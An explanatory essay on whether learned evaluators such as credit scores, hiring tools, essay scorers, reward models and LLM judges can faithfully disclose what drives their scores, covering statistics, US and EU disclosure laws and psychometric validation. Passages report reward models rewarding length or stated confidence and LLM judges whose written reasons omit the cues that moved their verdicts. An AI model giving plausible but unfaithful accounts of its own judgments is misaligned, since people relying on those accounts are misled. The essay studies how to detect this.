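# Can a Learned Model Truthfully State Which Features Drive Its Judgments?

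## What can "what are you assessing?" mean?

A learned evaluator is a model, trained on data, that scores, ranks or judges people, texts or the outputs of other models. Lenders use these models to decide on loans, employers to sort applicants, testing companies to grade essays, and AI developers to train and compare language models. People whose records or work these models evaluate often want to know what the model is assessing, and several laws now require someone to answer. The question has at least three meanings, and an answer that is correct under one can be false under another.

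Credit scores are probably the most familiar learned evaluators. The American company FICO (2026) turns the data in a person's credit report into a three-digit number, usually between 300 and 850, and says that 90% of the top US lenders use its scores. Hiring scores do something similar with job applications. Eightfold, a recruitment software company, rates a candidate's fit for a job from zero to five. According to Gizmodo, the inputs are job postings, the employer's desired skills, applications and, in some cases, LinkedIn. Applicants sued Eightfold in January 2026 because, Fortune (2026) reports, they could not see or correct the information about them. Eightfold calls the allegations meritless. The plaintiffs' complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, cites reports that nearly two-thirds of companies with more than 5,000 employees use AI to screen out candidates and that 38% use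 it to match and rank them.

As early as 1967, Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* described a program that graded high-school essays by counting features such as words, commas and spelling errors, then adding up the counts with weights chosen to match teachers' grades.

Two newer kinds of model, reward models and LLM judges, mostly grade the output of other models. A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number, which developers use to train a language model towards higher-scoring responses. That number is a learned signal of preference, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cautions that it is not necessarily a calibrated probability that the response is correct. The model usually returns nothing else, which makes it hard to tell which behaviours in the response drove the number, as *RewardExplainer* (2026)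 points out. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade or compare texts, and it often writes a rationale too. One can therefore ask an LLM judge directly what it is assessing and get a fluent reply, whereas somebody else has to answer for a credit score or a reward model.

### Three questions in one phrase

A feature is a property of the input that can change the evaluator's output, such as the length of an essay or the years of experience on a CV. Someone who asks what a model is assessing may want to know which features moved a particular score, for example why one applicant got a two. Or they may want to know which features move scores across everyone the model evaluates. Or they may be asking about the construct, which is the trait the score's makers set out to measure, such as writing ability or conscientiousness.

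FICO's public FAQ answers the question in all three senses. Each consumer's score comes with a list of "score factors", ordered by how much they affected that person's number. For scores in general, FICO puts payment history at about 35%, amounts owed at 30%, length of credit history at 15%, and credit mix and new credit at 10% each. The construct is how likely a person is to repay a credit obligation as agreed. The personal ranking can differ from the general one. Someone who has never missed a payment but has nearly exhausted every card could well find amounts owed at the top of their list, even though payment history has the largest general share. FICO warns that the importance of any factor depends on the whole report, so an application for new credit, for instance, can matter more for a person with few accounts.

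The construct question differs because nobody can observe a construct. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) describe how people infer constructs from things they can observe, through a model that links the two and rests on assumptions. They warn that computer scientists tend to treat a construct and the procedure for measuring it as the same thing. Often the procedure relies on a proxy, a feature that predicts the construct or the outcome without being part of it. Many US school districts, for example, use changes in students' test scores as a proxy for teacher effectiveness. The construct for COMPAS, a risk score used in the US justice system, is recidivism, which its documentation defines as a new arrest within two years. But some people reoffend without being arrested, and police arrest some people who have done nothing. Publishing every input to COMPAS with its exact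 weight would therefore not show whether the score measures reoffending.

"What are you assessing?" can ask which feature a system uses or which quantity it is meant to measure, and the two answers can differ widely. In a case that Jacobs and Wallach take from Human Rights Watch, the UK's Universal Credit system measured monthly income by totalling the wages paid into a claimant's account in a rolling one-month window. A person who received £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could have both payments counted in one window and appear to earn £2,000 a month. An official who told the claimant "the system uses the wages paid into your account" would have named the right feature, but the mistake was in how the system inferred monthly income from it.

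### An essay scorer that mostly counts words

The gap between these questions is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose an essay scorer computes

f = 0.9L + 0.1A

where L is the length of the essay and A is the quality of its argument. Both are on a standardised scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They have a correlation of 0.7, since students with more to argue tend to write more. The formula gives the attribute weights directly. An attribute weight is how much a judge's decision shifts when one feature changes and the others stay fixed, so here it is 0.9 for length and 0.1 for argument quality.

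Now the vendor checks the scorer against a good independent measure of argument quality. The correlation between f and A works out as follows:

- The covariance of f and A is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73.
- The variance of f is 0.9² + 0.1² + 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.946.
- The correlation is 0.73 / √0.946, or about 0.75.

A correlation of 0.75 is respectable. In one of Page's trials, four teachers and the computer graded the same 138 essays, and no two of the five sets of grades correlated above 0.61. Psychometricians would count the 0.75 as evidence of convergent validity, one of several components of validity that *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies to LLM judges. So the vendor announces that the scorer assesses argument quality.

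"It assesses argument quality" is badly wrong as a description of what moves the score, and it would mislead a student who relied on it. Improving the argument by one standard deviation, at the same length, adds 0.1 to the score, while padding the essay by one standard deviation of length adds 0.9. That padding would still raise the score unless it worsened the argument by at least nine standard deviations.

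Nearly all of the 0.75 correlation with argument quality comes through length. If the vendor deleted A from the formula, the correlation would fall only to 0.70. Ordinary essays also don't separate good scorers from bad ones very sharply. A scorer with the two weights swapped, 0.1 for length and 0.9 for argument, would correlate with this one at about 0.80. A counterfactual test, which changes one thing in the input and checks whether the output changes, does separate them. The correlation also depends on who is writing. If students learn that longer essays score higher and pad theirs until length is unrelated to argument quality, the correlation between f and A drops to 0.11, even though the formula is unchanged.

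Statisticians call the two quantities the beta weight and the structure coefficient. The beta weight is the predicted change in the outcome per unit of a feature, with the others held constant. The structure coefficient is the feature's correlation with the computed score. A feature that overlaps with others can have a low weight and a high structure coefficient. In *Investigating bias in squared regression structure coefficients*, Nimon, Zientek and Thompson (2015) advise researchers to look at both because they measure different things. The squared structure coefficient is the share of the score's variance that can be attributed to a feature if features may share credit. In the example, that share is 56% for argument quality and over 99% for length. These add up to more than 100% because the overlap counts twice. So "56% of the score reflects argument quality" and "argument quality has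 a weight of 0.1" are both correct statements about the same formula. A percentage in a disclosure could refer to either kind of quantity unless the speaker defines it.

Page's first scorer is a real counterpart to this invented example. It combined thirty features of 272 essays and reached a multiple correlation of 0.71 with the teachers' grades. The last column below shows each feature's structure coefficient, which is its correlation with those grades divided by 0.71, following the formula given by Nimon and colleagues.

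| Feature in Page's scorer | Correlation with teachers' grades | Weight in the formula | Correlation with the computer's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay length in words | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Average word length | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Number of common words | −0.48 | −0.07 | −0.68 |
| Number of commas | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.48 |

Essay length had the largest weight of all thirty features. Yet anyone who judged by correlation would conclude that the program cared far more about long words. (A real student could hardly change one of these features alone, since a longer essay usually has more commas. The weights describe the formula and only roughly describe what a writer can do.)

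Page openly said that the program measured stand-ins. He called the quality that interests a human judge a "trin", for intrinsic, and whatever the computer counts in its place a "prox", for approximation. At this stage he wanted to reproduce human grades, without much concern for how humans arrive at them.

A correlation of 0.7 between length and quality is at the high end of the realistic range. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) cites a review in which most studies found correlations of 0.50 to 0.70 between length and human scores. The paper's own data come from 2,722 upper-secondary students in Germany and Switzerland who wrote essays in English. Length accounted for a further 24% of the variance in expert ratings after the researchers controlled for English proficiency and background variables. All of these figures use human scores to stand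 for quality, and human graders may overrate long essays.

People disagree about whether long essays are scored too high. Some argue that an argument needs room to develop and that writing a lot in thirty minutes in a foreign language is a sign of skill. Others see a bias that rewards wordiness. This matters for the third question because, if the construct is writing ability and that includes fluency, length is partly a component of the construct and only partly a proxy for it. A vendor could then defend saying "it assesses writing ability" about a scorer, even though saying "it assesses argument quality" about the same scorer is misleading.

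Reward models have the same problem with length. They often give high scores to long responses whether or not the responses are helpful, according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), which also looks at paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that part of the correlation between length and reward tracks real differences in content, so the correlation alone doesn't show how much of the reward is for length itself. Changing one feature while keeping the rest of the response fixed gives better evidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment of this kind by Leng and colleagues, in which reward models gave higher scores to otherwise identical responses that ended with a higher stated confidence.

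### Faithful, plausible, honest and true

"It assesses argument quality" is easy to believe because it describes what a grader should do and a correlation supports it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls this property plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people, and distinguishes it from faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the output. An explanation can have either property without the other. The paper suggests that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, and gives the example of a judge who sees a recidivism prediction with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

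They also argue that people cannot detect unfaithfulness by reading explanations carefully, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. A useful explanation can also be unfaithful. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

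Perfect faithfulness is probably too much to ask, since any explanation simplifies. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to grade faithfulness by degree and to allow that an explanation may hold for some inputs and fail for others. "Mostly length" is a faithful account of the essay scorer in general, but it is wrong for an essay of exactly average length with an outstanding argument (L = 0, A = 2). That essay scores 0.2 above the mean, entirely because of its argument.

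An explanation can go wrong by omission, when it leaves out a factor that mattered, or by false attribution, when it names one that did not. The vendor's statement about the essay scorer clearly omits length. It is not quite a false attribution, because argument quality does have a small weight. If the vendor deleted that term from the formula, the statement would become a false attribution, though the scores would barely change. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) measures omission in LLM judges by changing a superficial cue in the material and recording how often the verdict shifts and how often the written reason mentions the cue. If the verdict shifts often but the reasons rarely mention the cue, the reasons are leaving out something that influenced the judge. To detect false attribution, one instead changes the factor that the reason does name and checks whether the verdict shifts.

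None of this has to involve lying, because a speaker can believe a false statement. The vendor with its 0.75 may be honest. Another vendor might wrongly believe that its scorer weighs arguments, and tell a rival that the scorer only counts words. That vendor would be lying, but its statement would be nearly true. A rule against deception would apply to the second vendor but not the first, even though the first is the one misinforming students.

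It also matters who is speaking. The vendor can look up the weights, or at least run counterfactual tests on its own model, so it can often avoid honest mistakes. An employer or lender typically has only the vendor's account of the model, and can repeat a falsehood in good faith. But it knows things about the decision that the vendor may not, such as the cut-off it applied. For example, FICO scores ignore income, but lenders may consider it separately, so a completely accurate account of the score can still poorly explain why someone was refused a loan.

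A third possible speaker is an explanation tool, a program that estimates which parts of the input mattered. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes tools that delete or replace words and measure the change in output, tools that use gradients (the model's sensitivity to tiny changes in its input), tools that fit a simple model around a single case, and tools that compute Shapley values, which divide credit for the output among the features. A tool has no beliefs, so its report can be true or false but not honest or dishonest. Honesty applies to the person who presents the report and decides how much confidence to express in it.

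The question can also be put to the model itself. An LLM judge can produce a self-explanation, its own statement of why it gave an answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) describes such statements as "highly plausible, questionably faithful", partly because the model generates the explanation by the same process as the verdict, without access to information about how it reached that verdict. It is hard to tell whether a language model believes what it writes, and so whether it can be honest in the ordinary sense, but it is easier to check whether its statement is true. For example, if an LLM judge writes that it preferred an essay for its argument, someone can pad the losing essay without changing its argument, then rerun the comparison to see whether the verdict changes.

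## What must be disclosed by law?

A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to tell people which characteristics, factors or logic an automated evaluation uses. Mandates differ in when they require disclosure. Some employers must describe a tool before it evaluates anyone. US lenders must give reasons after they refuse an applicant. In the EU, a person can ask a company to explain the logic of an automated decision. The timing limits what can be disclosed, since a notice given before an interview cannot explain scores that have not been computed yet.

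### Characteristics, before the interview

The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act took effect in January 2020. It covers employers that ask applicants for recorded interviews and analyse the recordings with AI, for jobs based in Illinois. Its central section, the Illinois General Assembly's *Disclosure of the use of artificial intelligence analysis*, requires the employer, before the interview, to tell each applicant that AI may analyse the video, to explain how the AI works and "what general types of characteristics it uses to evaluate applicants", and to obtain consent. An employer may not use AI to evaluate an applicant who has not consented.

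The word "characteristics" could mean features or constructs. One employer might list features the software looks at, such as word choice, speaking speed and facial expression, while another might list constructs, such as enthusiasm and communication skills. Both notices seem to fit the act's wording. A developer could check the claim about word choice by looking at the software's inputs, but checking the claim about enthusiasm would require evidence that the scores track enthusiasm.

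The Illinois section does not explicitly require the employer's description to be accurate. But applicants consent to evaluation by the program "as described in the information provided", so if the description was wrong, the employer arguably never had consent for the evaluation it carried out.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion in hiring and promotion. At least ten business days before using such a tool, an employer or employment agency must tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which job qualifications and characteristics the tool will use. "Qualifications" suggests features such as a degree or a licence, but "characteristics" is as ambiguous as in Illinois. The law again sets no explicit accuracy standard for the notice.

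The city also requires that an independent auditor audit the tool for bias within the year before use, and that the employer publish a summary. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, or how highly it scores them. It does not test whether the tool measures the qualifications in the notice. A tool that scored candidates at random would probably do well in the audit, because it would select every group at about the same rate.

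### Reasons, after a refusal

US credit law is much stricter about accuracy. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require creditors to give specific reasons, normally within thirty days, to anyone against whom they take "adverse action". This includes denying an application, closing an account, worsening its terms or refusing to raise a credit limit.

The most detailed account of the duty is *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B. A creditor must state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, and it may not simply tell applicants that they fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to "accurately describe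 the factors actually considered or scored". A creditor that used a scoring system may list only factors that the system scored and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. These rules prohibit false attribution and omission, at least for the main factors.

Under the commentary, a creditor must disclose the age of the applicant's car if it was a principal reason, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The creditor also may not pick the closest item on a standard form. A copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile gives the example of a creditor that considers references from banks but not from finance companies. Its notice should read "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would describe a factor it did not use.

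However, the creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short or how many more years would have been enough. In terms of attribute weights, the applicant learns that a feature had a large effect in their case, but not the exact size of the effect and sometimes not its direction.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a separate law, requires its own notices. *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, published in Consumer Compliance Outlook, lists when creditors must give them, for example after refusing credit because of third-party information about an applicant's character or mode of living. If a credit score contributed to the refusal, the creditor must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries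 was one of them. These factors resemble the "score factors" that FICO supplies. The CFPB points out that disclosing them does not satisfy Regulation B, since a lender may have refused someone because of something the score ignores, such as income.

### What if the lender doesn't know the reason?

Some creditors use machine learning models so complex that the creditors cannot accurately identify why an applicant was rejected. The CFPB's 2022 circular said that the duty to give specific and accurate reasons still applied to them, and that not understanding their own methods was no defence. A creditor may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give those reasons.

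In an endnote, the CFPB addressed the workaround of running an explanation tool on the model afterwards. It noted that such explanations only approximate the model, that creditors must be able to validate the approximation, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. A lender would therefore need a reason for each applicant and some evidence that its method for finding reasons works.

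The CFPB withdrew its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) on May 12, 2025, according to an entry in the library of the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group. The withdrawal removed the agency's statement about complex models and explanation tools, but it did not change the regulation or the commentary that the circular quoted.

The CFPB amended Regulation B itself in April 2026, effective July 21. According to GAO, the auditor of the US Congress, the amendments concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special purpose credit programs, which direct credit to disadvantaged groups. None of these is the duty to give reasons, and the CustomsMobile copy of the regulation, last checked for updates on August 24, still has the wording about "factors actually used". So the accuracy requirement remains, but lenders no longer have official guidance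 on what it means for a model they cannot interpret.

One of the amendments may still make a truthful reason less useful. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the CFPB now holds that the act does not cover disparate impact, which is harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face. An applicant might learn from an accurate notice that a lender scored the age of their car, and suspect that this factor mostly hurts one ethnic group. Under the new rule, they could not challenge it under the act on that ground alone. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued over the amendments on October 29, 2026. NCLC is one of the two organisations representing them.

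### Logic, on request

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person can request this information, and the company that controls the data must answer, normally within a month. For years it was unclear how much a company had to reveal. The leading ruling on this question is the European Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which arose from a dispute over a phone contract.

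A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency appealed, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything it had not already told her.

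The agency gave her a score but explained little beyond stating that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand how the agency had predicted her behaviour, and that the agency had broken Article 15.

Even a true statement of equal weighting can be uninformative. Suppose an agency rates a person's age, address and sex from 0 to 100 and averages the three ratings, so each has a weight of one third. If the ratings for age run from 0 to 90 across the population, while those for address run only from 45 to 55, age can move the final score by 30 points and address by about 3. CK cannot learn about that difference, or the ratings she received, from the weights alone.

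Winning in court did not get her an explanation. She asked the City Council of Vienna to enforce the decision. The council refused on the ground that the agency had met its obligation, although the agency had supplied nothing new since the ruling. CK then took the council to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency actually had to hand over. The expert's minimum list contained:

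- the personal data the agency had processed to form its factors, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value CK received on each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, for example which ages count as equivalent.

With these items someone could recompute CK's score. For verification, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced by the same calculation rule in the six months before and after CK's. An agency could hand over a formula that it had never used but that reproduces one person's score, but it would be hard to make such a formula fit a year of other people's scores.

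The information the agency gave CK, including her score, indicated that she had very good credit standing, but the assessment that reached the phone company had found her unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear indications that the disclosure to CK was factually wrong. It reasoned that the right would be worthless if she had no means of checking, because any company could supply incorrect information. It referred a long list of questions to the European Court of Justice.

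### What the court decided

Before answering, the court waited for its own judgment in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. In December 2023, it held in that case that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party relies on it heavily. So although the phone company refused the contract, an agency whose score was decisive can owe an explanation too.

In February 2025 the court ruled that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation. Even when the process is complex, the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

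The judges suggested that, for profiling like CK's, it could be sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This amounts to reporting a counterfactual test. It gives the applicant more than Regulation B does, because "with two more years at your address, you would have passed" includes a direction and an amount. A company can also find this out by rerunning the model, without an approximate explanation of its internals, but it has to rerun the right model. If Dun & Bradstreet had one calculation for CK and another for the phone company, even a perfectly computed counterfactual from CK's calculation would not have explained the refusal to her.

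The court said that if the agency had simply failed to give CK the profile it produced for the phone company, she could obtain it through her ordinary right of access to her data. If the two results differed, the court said, an explanation of the difference would be part of the "logic involved", and the agency would have to explain how it arrived at the result used in the decision.

The court ruled that if a company believes an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would compromise a business secret. EU law does not allow this, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

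The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful, not only plausible. Yet the court did not adopt the expert's list or hold that CK must receive enough material to check the explanation herself. An explanation short enough for most people to understand will usually lack the detail needed to verify it, and adding that detail would make it look much like the formula the court considered unhelpful. The ruling partly addresses this by letting an authority or a court inspect what the company wants to keep secret. How well that works depends on whether anyone there recomputes the score.

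Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer (the organisation using a system). It covers decisions the deployer bases on output from most of the systems the act lists as high-risk, including many for hiring, education and credit. An affected person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, Article 86 can apply when a human makes the final decision with the system's help. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

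Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the act's rules for high-risk systems, including those that determine which systems count as high-risk. The August date may therefore have changed, so it is worth checking against the text currently in force.

### Colorado takes the reasons out and puts them back

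In 2024, Colorado passed a broad AI law, Senate Bill 24-205. It would have required a deployer whose high-risk system contributed to an adverse decision to tell the affected person the principal reasons for the decision, how and how much the system contributed, and what data the system processed. The law never took effect. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's xAI sued over it in April 2026. xAI and the state's attorney general then jointly asked a federal court to pause enforcement, and the court agreed on April 27, according to the National Law Review.

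Colorado legislators introduced a replacement bill on May 1 and the governor signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's record for *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The replacement applies to decisions from January 1, 2027. It drops the duties on algorithmic discrimination that were at the core of xAI's suit, which makes many of the company's claims moot, according to the National Law Review. It also omits the old law's "detailed consumer disclosures", according to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*.

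The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), requires a deployer to give notice before it uses a tool that will materially influence a decision about a job, a home, a loan or certain other opportunities. A posted public notice is enough. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer must send them, within thirty days, a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. The deployer must also explain how to exercise rights to correction and human review, and how to find out the tool's name, version and developer and the types and sources of personal data it used.

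None of those items is a reason for the decision, so a rejected applicant could receive a notice that an automated score counted for half of it, along with a list of data types, and still not know what lowered the score. The law does use the phrase "principal factors" in its definition of meaningful human review, which requires the reviewer to have enough information to understand the tool's intended use, its material limitations, its categories of inputs and the principal factors behind the output. The definition does not require the reviewer to pass these on to the applicant, who gets a review only on request and only as far as it is commercially reasonable.

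The law left the details to the attorney general, whose office drafted rules that restored the requirement to give reasons. The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), was filed on August 11, 2026, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The draft required the notice to the consumer to describe the principal reasons for the outcome specifically and accurately. As in Regulation B, a reference to internal standards was too vague, while "credit score and length of employment" was specific enough.

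The draft went further than Regulation B in places. If a reason was an inference, the deployer had to identify it and the data behind it. For example, an employer that rejected someone after inferring their socioeconomic status from their employment history and location would have to disclose both the inference and the data it used. If a reason was a score, the person was entitled to the number. A deployer that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would break the law, which is close to the position the CFPB withdrew.

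Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions of a revised draft of October 6 went beyond the statute. One provision presumed that a tool had influenced a decision if the tool's output concerned the person, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw argued that this confuses correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. The argument is sound, and the same distinction separates a structure coefficient from a weight. But the presumption was rebuttable, and the deployer has the records of what the reviewer looked at, so it seems reasonable to ask the deployer for them.

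Crenshaw also opposed giving people their scores, arguing that someone could use them to reverse-engineer a model. The Chamber wanted deployers to disclose only the categories of data behind a score. That would protect the model, but it would also withhold information a person needs to notice a contradiction like the one in CK's case.

PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on December 2 that the department has adopted final rules. The rules extend to loan servicing and debt collection and set out when a company can decline a request for human review. Since the department revised the text after August, the final wording on principal reasons may differ from the draft. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties. Until 2030, a company will normally get sixty days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible,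 unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

### California and Connecticut

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. California's rules cover fewer systems, because they apply only to tools that make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, and only to businesses that are large or deal heavily in personal data. But they require more disclosure at the outset. Before using a tool, a business must tell people which categories of personal information affect the tool's output and how the business uses that output. On request, it must also explain how the tool processed the person's own information, including the parameters and the specific output.

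Parts of Connecticut's 2026 CART Act have applied since October 1. According to Mills, when employers there give the advance notice of mass layoffs that US law requires, they must disclose whether the layoffs involved AI. Workers therefore learn whether AI played a part, but not what any system assessed.

### Which question does each duty answer?

The table sets each duty against the three things a person might mean by "what are you assessing?"

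| Duty | What moved this person's score? | What moves scores in general? | What is the score meant to measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois video interview act | Not covered | General types of characteristics | Only if the employer lists traits |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Not covered | Job qualifications and characteristics | Only if the employer lists traits |
| Regulation B | Principal reasons for the decision, without how or why | Not covered | Not covered |
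| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Procedure and principles applied to the person's data | Partly, in the same explanation | Not covered |
| EU AI Act Article 86 | Main elements of the decision and the system's role | Not covered | Not covered |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The tool's role; principal factors go to the human reviewer | Types and sources of data, on request | Intended use, to the human reviewer |
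| Colorado draft rules, August 2026 | Principal reasons, inferences and any score | Types of data and each source by name, on request | The label of the score or inference |
| California regulations | How the system processed the person's information | Categories of information that affect the output | The system's specific purpose |
| Connecticut layoff notices | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

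If a law requires disclosing what a score is supposed to measure, the person making the disclosure only has to name it. The Colorado draft includes a sample disclosure in which a tenant pays a larger deposit because of a score of 82 out of 100 for the likelihood of property damage. The landlord has to report the score correctly and name the data behind it, in this case rental history and credit score. But the landlord doesn't have to show that tenants who score 82 damage more property than tenants who score 20. If those tenants don't cause more damage, every item in the notice could be accurate and the tenant would still have a false idea of what the score measures.

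A few provisions come closer to requiring evidence. California normally requires businesses to offer an opt-out or a human appeal, but Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for tools used solely to assess someone's ability to perform in a hiring or admission decision. The exception applies only if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. This makes validity a legal condition for the exception, but not something the applicant is told about. Regulation B lets creditors score an applicant's age directly only in a system that is validated with accepted statistical methods and periodically revalidated. This validation gives fairly direct evidence of whether the score predicts repayment, as it is meant to, but the creditor need not share that evidence with applicants.

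The Colorado draft's part about chatbots requires companies that run them to measure users' risk of suicide with a method that researchers have tested for reliability, validity, sensitivity and specificity. The draft does not require equivalent testing for a score that helps decide who gets a job or an apartment.

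## How do psychometricians establish what a test measures?

The landlord in Colorado's sample notice could label a number "likelihood of property damage" without showing that it predicts damage. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of abilities and personality, treat a claim like "this test measures conscientiousness" as a hypothesis about the scores. Validation means gathering evidence that the scores support both this interpretation and the use someone makes of them.

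*Reliability and Validity* (2018), a textbook chapter, explains why the older definition of a valid test, one that measures what it is supposed to measure, proved inadequate. One could build an extroversion test around having a loud voice, but it would probably do badly at predicting who makes a good telemarketer. Most constructs are also hard to define well enough to check a test against them, though typing speed is one of the few easy cases.

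Even a competent author can be wrong about what a test measures, because people's answers depend on more than the content of the questions. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) mentions a reasoning test called Interpretation of Data. Its scores did reflect reasoning, but the name gives no sign that they also depended strongly on a tendency to answer "probably true" instead of "certainly true", whatever the question was about.

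### A network of predictions

Before the 1950s, psychologists usually validated a test by correlating it with a criterion, meaning an outcome or another measure that they accepted as the standard. This works for a multiple-choice spelling test, which can be compared with dictation, but it works badly for traits like hostility or anxiety, where the criterion may be no better than the test. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of "compulsive rigidity" that counts the dots a patient draws when copying a figure, with a psychiatrist's rating as the criterion. The psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The dot count may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening the blotter.

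Cronbach and Meehl proposed testing the construct and the test together. A theory of anxiety, for example, predicts how anxious people will behave, which groups will be more anxious than others, and which other traits should be unrelated to anxiety. They call the system of laws that makes up such a theory a nomological network, and a construct gets its meaning from its place in that network. Some of the laws link constructs to each other, and at least some must link constructs to observations.

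Suppose test X correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. A tester who only wants to predict sweating needs just that correlation and a description of the study. But to claim that X measures proneness to anxiety, the tester must also address rival explanations. For example, X might measure academic aspiration, and ambitious students might sweat more when they fail.

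Cronbach and Meehl then add some hypothetical findings. X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients with anxiety score higher on average than patients with depression, who score higher than people with no diagnosis. X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, although it should correlate with both if it measured aspiration. These results are consistent with the anxiety interpretation but not with the aspiration one.

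When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test or in the theory, and a researcher cannot tell which from one correlation. A determined author therefore has some room to explain failures away. Cronbach and Meehl answer that the steps of inference must be explicit and public, and that nobody can maintain a claim through repeated negative results. "Rationalization is not construct validation," they write. Even when predictions succeed, a researcher adopts a construct only provisionally and never proves it correct.

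They also wanted researchers to say how far a test measures its construct. Their example is a test of creativity, with creativity defined as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 16% (0.40²) of its reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If it correlates at 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, at least 36% probably does. The creative share is then between 36% and 84%. A test vendor could publish a range like this instead of only naming the construct.

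All this takes a lot of work. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow the advice to quantify construct validity with such networks, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### Two traits, two methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this reasoning into a procedure. Every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, and the method can also affect scores. For example, when one person rates another on several traits, a good general impression tends to raise all the ratings, which is called the halo effect. In 1920 the psychologist E. L. Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, which he thought unreasonably high.

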